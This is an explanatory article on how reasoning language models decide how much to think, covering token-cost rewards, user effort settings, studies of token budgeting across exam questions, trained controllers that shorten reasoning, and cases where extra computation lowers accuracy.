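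## Do reasoning models spend their thinking where it pays?

A reasoning model can vary its computation by writing more or fewer tokens before it answers, which requires no special layers. Training can teach it to write less on easy questions with little or no loss of accuracy. But when researchers gave open-weight models a single token budget for several questions, the models worked through them roughly in the order listed and almost entirely ignored how many points each was worth. Extra training or a separate controller can improve such choices. In some tasks, though, more thinking makes the result worse, regardless of how much computation is available.

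### Paying for each token

Reasoning models learn mainly from whether their final answers are right. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) explains that DeepSeek-R1's training gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. A correct answer after 10,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 100, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to stop early.

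De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, added a price. Their reward applies the value of computation to a whole chain of reasoning:

reward = ln(probability of the right answer with the reasoning) − ln(probability without it) − *γ* × number of tokens

The model being trained supplies both probabilities, and *γ* is the penalty per token. If reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or 1.39. If the model would have given the right answer 80% of the time anyway, the gain is at most 0.22, which makes long reasoning harder to justify on easy questions.

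With *γ* set to 0.1, a gain of 1.39 offsets the penalty on only about 14 tokens. The trained models wrote far more, because training compares chains only with each other. The model writes four chains for each question, and training keeps those that score above the average of the four. A chain with a negative reward can therefore be kept if the others are worse, whereas the one-step rule in rational metareasoning would stop the thinking.

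De Sabbata and colleagues compared this method with STaR, which trains a model on reasoning chains that led to the right answer, whatever their length. They called a question easy if the model could answer it without reasoning.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | STaR | 47.4% | 195 | 128 |
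| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Price on tokens | 50.1% | 145 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | STaR | 61.9% | 202 | 130 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Price on tokens | 63.5% | 139 | 89 |

Across four sets of test questions, the two models wrote an average of 23% and 32% fewer tokens than when trained with STaR, and 35% and 42% fewer than untrained models prompted with worked examples. Accuracy stayed the same or rose, so the method improved the tradeoff between accuracy and length.

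Only the smaller model became more selective. It cut its reasoning by 44% on easy questions and 26% on hard ones. The larger model cut both by 31%, so it adapted to difficulty no better than under STaR. The larger model's accuracy also fell from 40.2% to 36.4% on a broad knowledge test not used in training, although the error margins overlap.

Shortening the reasoning of newer models has sometimes lowered their accuracy. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a length penalty that adapts to the problem. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 28% less and lost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the 32-billion-parameter model wrote 40% less and lost 2.5. That tradeoff is worthwhile for many uses, but it only moves the model along the existing frontier between length and accuracy. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) warn that a model with a shorter chain of reasoning may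 only have stopped sooner. To find out whether it also reasons more efficiently, they compare two runs on the same question at equal lengths of reasoning.

### Effort settings

Many models now let the user choose how much the model thinks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, each with about five or six effort settings, according to Raschka. For such a setting to work, the model has to learn to connect a label in its prompt with an amount of reasoning.

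One method, SABER, sorts training problems by how much thinking they need. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues measured how many tokens a model used on each problem and assigned the problem to a budget tier. During training, the model received an instruction naming the tier and a reward that depended on length, so it learned to keep to the tier.

A user who asks for a fixed number of tokens has to know in advance how hard the question is. *E1*, another training method, avoids this by using relative effort levels. The prompt specifies a level, and the reward depends on both that level and the problem. At the highest level, the trained model adapts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty. Effort levels can also be continuous. Thinking Machines' *thinking effort* guide describes a model, Inkling, that accepts any number from 0 to just below 1 and defaults to 0.9.

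Anthropic's Claude models combine a setting with a decision of their own. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for programmers, Claude judges on each request whether to think and for how long. It may answer a simple factual question at once and think at length about a difficult bug in the same conversation. The effort setting changes how readily it thinks:

- At "low", it skips thinking on simple tasks.
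- At "high", the default on most of the models, it thinks on most requests that benefit from it.
- At "max", nothing limits the length of its thinking.

Even the "max" setting doesn't guarantee that Claude will think on every request. Its choice of whether to think is learned metareasoning inside a single model, whereas the GPT-5 router chose between two models.

The setting is only a soft guide. Programmers can also set a hard limit on tokens, but it covers the thinking and the answer together, so long thinking can leave too little room for the answer. They can give Claude instructions in plain language, such as to respond directly when in doubt. The effect depends on the wording, and on Claude Haiku 5.5 such a request doesn't reliably reduce thinking. Anthropic advises programmers to measure quality, speed and token use on their own tasks, and gives no figures for how often Claude decides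 correctly.

### Who sets the price of thinking?

In all these systems, the model estimates how much thinking would help, but people decide what a token is worth. Developers do this by choosing the reward, and users do it by choosing an effort level. De Sabbata and colleagues chose *γ* to put the gains from thinking and the penalty for tokens on a similar scale, so its value doesn't reflect what anyone's time or money is worth.

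Letting the user set the tradeoff between accuracy and thinking time makes some sense. The user knows how urgent the answer is and how much a mistake would matter, while the model is better placed to judge how much thinking would help. But one setting often covers many requests. The same tradeoff then applies to a question about a drug dose and a request for a pun, unless the user changes the setting or the model infers the stakes from the wording. Lieder and Griffiths's model of human strategy choice, by contrast, could estimate the value of time from experience.

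When several questions share one token budget, the task itself determines what a model gives up by using a token on one question, because that token is no longer available for the others. Suppose a model has 3,000 tokens. One question is worth 10 points and needs all 3,000, while two others are worth 6 points each and need 1,500 tokens each. The model should skip the 10-point question and answer the other two for 12 points, because they offer more points per token.

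### An exam with one token budget

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models make such choices. The models took math exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with 50 exams of each length. They were two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

Each model saw all the questions and their point values at the start and had one token budget for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. The researchers counted how many tokens it used on each question. The table gives average correlations, where 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect reversal.

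| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and order on the page | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models spent fewer tokens on later questions in an exam, and this bias grew with the exam's length. Point values had almost no effect. The models spent more tokens on harder questions, but this effect was weaker in longer exams, where planning mattered most. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models think longer about a hard question because they keep going once they've started, rather than because they decided to in advance.

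In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 40% of the questions on average, DeepSeek-V4 Pro on 29% and Flash on 23%. Working on few questions makes sense if they are the ones that offer the most points per token. To estimate this, the researchers had each model attempt every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of ten-question exams, 59% of the questions a model worked on were among its best by this measure, the same as a random choice would give, while 76% were among the earliest in the exam.

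About 32% of the tokens in those exams went to questions that the model had also failed in its separate attempt. Some of this waste was unavoidable, since a model's failures can't be known beforehand, and one failure doesn't prove that the model can't answer the question.

The two strongest models lost the most points when the questions were badly ordered. In one version of the exam, easy questions were worth the most points. When the hard questions came first instead of the easy ones, the average scores of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro fell by 16 and 19 percentage points. The other five models' average scores changed by less than 3 points.

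When the prompt told the five smaller models to plan how to divide their thinking, they worked on 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%. But they still followed page order almost as closely as before, and point values mattered no more than they had.

Fan and colleagues also compared the models' own division of the budget with a fixed policy that gave each question a separate prompt and an equal share of the tokens. On average, the models' own division scored 2.6 points higher with 5 questions, 0.4 lower with 10, and 5.0 lower with 20, where all seven models did worse. Separate prompts also prevent questions from interfering with one another, so poor rationing may not explain the whole difference.

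Four of the models took similar exams on computer code, and again worked through the questions almost exactly in the order given. No GPT, Claude or Gemini model took either kind of exam, so the study doesn't show whether a model like GPT-6 Astra, which explored the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, would ration tokens better.

### Training a model to ration

A likely cause of these failures is that the usual training rewards one answer at a time and doesn't penalize a model for leaving no tokens for the next question. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) changed this training for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each of their exams has three math problems, which the model must take in a fixed order, and a total budget of 1,024 or 512 tokens.

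Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to label each problem before solving it. The label either predicts the solution's length (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or marks the problem to be skipped. The training labels come from the model's own attempts, and problems it repeatedly failed are labeled "skip". In the second stage, the model learns by trial and error on whole exams. It earns a point for a problem only if the answer is right and the solution's length matches the label.

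The hardest test put the difficult problems first and allowed 512 tokens. After training, the model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is over 400 times larger and had no such training, scored 0.49.

Much of this improvement came from solving problems better or more briefly rather than from rationing. A version trained similarly but without announcing lengths scored 0.68, so the announcements account for only 0.25 of the 0.78-point gain. With 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, that version scored 1.19, slightly above the full method's 1.12. With 4,096 tokens, enough to make rationing much less important, the full method still outscored the original model, 1.13 to 0.64.

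The trained model's announced lengths matched the actual ones 87% to 92% of the time. This could reflect accurate self-knowledge, but a model can also get a match by writing to the length it announced. The skill carried over to exams with four or five problems. Because the problems come in a fixed order, the model can skip one but can't start with the best one, so this setup covers only part of what Fan and colleagues tested.

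### Adding a controller

Another approach leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a second model to supervise it. In Wen, Han and colleagues' *MetaCtrl* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter controller reads the reasoning at the ends of paragraphs, then either lets it continue or prompts the reasoner to write more concisely, skip inessential steps, or stop and answer.

The controller learns from results, earning −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 if the correct answer is short compared with other correct solutions to the same problem. If three correct solutions take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1, so even the longest earns more than a short wrong answer.

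The researchers trained the controller with one reasoning model and then used it with others. The table gives averages over four sets of math and science questions.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50% |
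| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% |

Three of the four models became more accurate while writing about half as many tokens, and the fourth lost almost no accuracy, so the controller improved the tradeoff between accuracy and length. The token counts exclude the controller's own computation, but Wen and colleagues report that total response time also fell substantially on equal hardware. The strongest competing method on the Qwen3 models, ASAG, was almost as accurate but saved only 27% to 31% of the tokens.

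Training the controller mattered more than its general ability. When the researchers used larger general-purpose models as the controller, including GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5.2, several of them cut difficult reasoning short. GPT-5.6-Luna lowered accuracy on one math test from 85.2% to 76.4%, while the small trained controller raised it to 88.0%. The small controller made the same mistake before training, when it let reasoning continue only 0.6% of the time on the test's hardest problems. After training, it let reasoning continue 77.2% of the time on those problems.

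The results also depended heavily on the size of the bonus for short solutions. Doubling it reduced accuracy on another math test from 74.7% to 59.0%, well below the 73.5% that the reasoner achieved alone. Only one of the five reward combinations that the researchers tried improved accuracy on all five sets of questions.

Controllers can also direct much longer projects. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent at Meta in which "workers" attempt the task and a controller assigns the work. The controller repeats four steps:

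1. It reviews new results and updates a short summary of progress.
2. It lists possible next steps, such as checking a doubtful part of a proof or starting again.
3. It judges which step is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
4. It gives workers their instructions and the earlier results they need, or submits an answer.

The comparison agent used the same workers but chose each action in a single step, using the full history. Both agents could make up to 1,200 model calls for rebuilding programs and 100 for the other tasks, including the controller's calls. Each cell gives the comparison agent's score and then the new agent's, in percent.

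| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long chains of reasoning | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The new agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by about 4 points on average. Some of the gaps are small, and there were only 30 proof problems, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck.

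Although the agents had equal allowances, the comparison agent stopped after about 18% of its calls when rebuilding programs with GPT-5.5, while the new agent used nearly all of its allowance or slightly more. Some of the gain may therefore come from working longer. With Opus 4.8, however, the comparison agent gained little from extra work alone, scoring 62.7% with 376 calls and 65.3% with 768.

The controller also has to improve results enough to justify the calls it uses. With an allowance of 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% under the new agent and 62.7% under the simpler one. The researchers wrote the four steps by hand and relied on the underlying models' existing judgment instead of training the controller for its job, so this is not quite learned metareasoning.

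The controller's judgment was sometimes good. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proof problems, its verdicts ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the workers' confidence in their own proofs, which was barely better than chance.

### When more thinking does harm

Dahal and colleagues' agent did worse than the simpler one on chess problems. In the runs they sampled, further checking seemed to make the agent abandon correct answers.

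Rechecking can make a model less accurate if it is usually right already. Suppose rechecking corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A model that is right half the time improves to 60%, but one that is right 90% of the time falls to 84% because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. At these rates, rechecking helps only if the model's initial accuracy is below 75%. A perfectly rational thinker would avoid this loss by giving weak new evidence little weight, but a language model may not.

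*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that an obvious remedy, thinking longer only when the model is uncertain, can backfire. The study tested three small language models as agents in six environments. At each step, the agent could act at once or first use extra computation to try out and compare possible actions. The researchers measured how much the extra computation improved the outcome, and whether it helped more when the model was more uncertain, as measured by entropy. The table gives the correlations between entropy and improvement for four of the environments.

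| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping on a website | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Writing code | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Checking facts | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Answering questions from documents | −0.33 | 0.18 | −0.35 |

In the shopping task, extra computation helped every model more when uncertainty was higher. In the other three tasks, whether uncertainty made extra computation more or less useful depended on the model. In fact checking, higher uncertainty favored more computation for Llama but immediate action for Phi.

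Li and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. An agent may be unsure because it has several workable options, such as different ways to write a function, and trying them shows which is best. Or it may be unsure because it lacks a fact or has misread the situation. Its trials then start from the same faulty understanding and can reinforce the error. Searching for new documents might help in that case, but thinking more about the old ones won't.

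Their simplified model shows how a mixture of the two can reverse the overall relationship:

correlation ≈ *β* − (*α* + *β*) × share of steps where the agent lacks a sound basis

Here *β* is how strongly uncertainty predicts benefit when the agent is choosing among workable options, and *α* is how strongly it predicts harm when the agent lacks a sound basis. If both are 0.4, the correlation is 0.16 when the agent lacks a sound basis on 30% of steps and −0.16 when it lacks one on 70%. Models differ in their knowledge, so the share of steps without a sound basis can vary between models on the same task.

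An experiment only partly supports this explanation. When the researchers gave the agent the evidence it needed to answer questions from documents, the correlation rose from −0.04 to 0.31, as the explanation predicts. But when they withheld evidence, the correlation also rose, to 0.12, although the explanation predicts a fall.

There is good evidence that extra computation can lower success rates. With Qwen3-4B, acting immediately succeeded on 37.0% of fact-checking tasks. A method that used extra computation when candidate actions disagreed succeeded on 32.2% and used over 16 times as many tokens.

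Li and colleagues' method, DIAL, learns the direction from experience. It chooses steps at random, compares the results with and without extra computation, and fits a simple formula to features such as the model's uncertainty and the number of steps taken. It has to do this separately for each model and task. DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 comparisons with six other methods. When the researchers reversed the learned direction with Qwen3-4B, its success rate fell by 23 to 37 percentage points in three of the six environments and by less than 3 in the other three.

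DIAL did less well against the best fixed choice. On questions from documents, Qwen3-4B succeeded 97.0% of the time when it always used extra computation and 95.2% of the time with DIAL, which used about a quarter fewer tokens. In shopping, DIAL matched the success rate of always using extra computation with less than half the tokens. But in Plancraft, where extra computation usually hurt, an agent that never used it succeeded 29.8% of the time, while DIAL succeeded 23.3% of the time.
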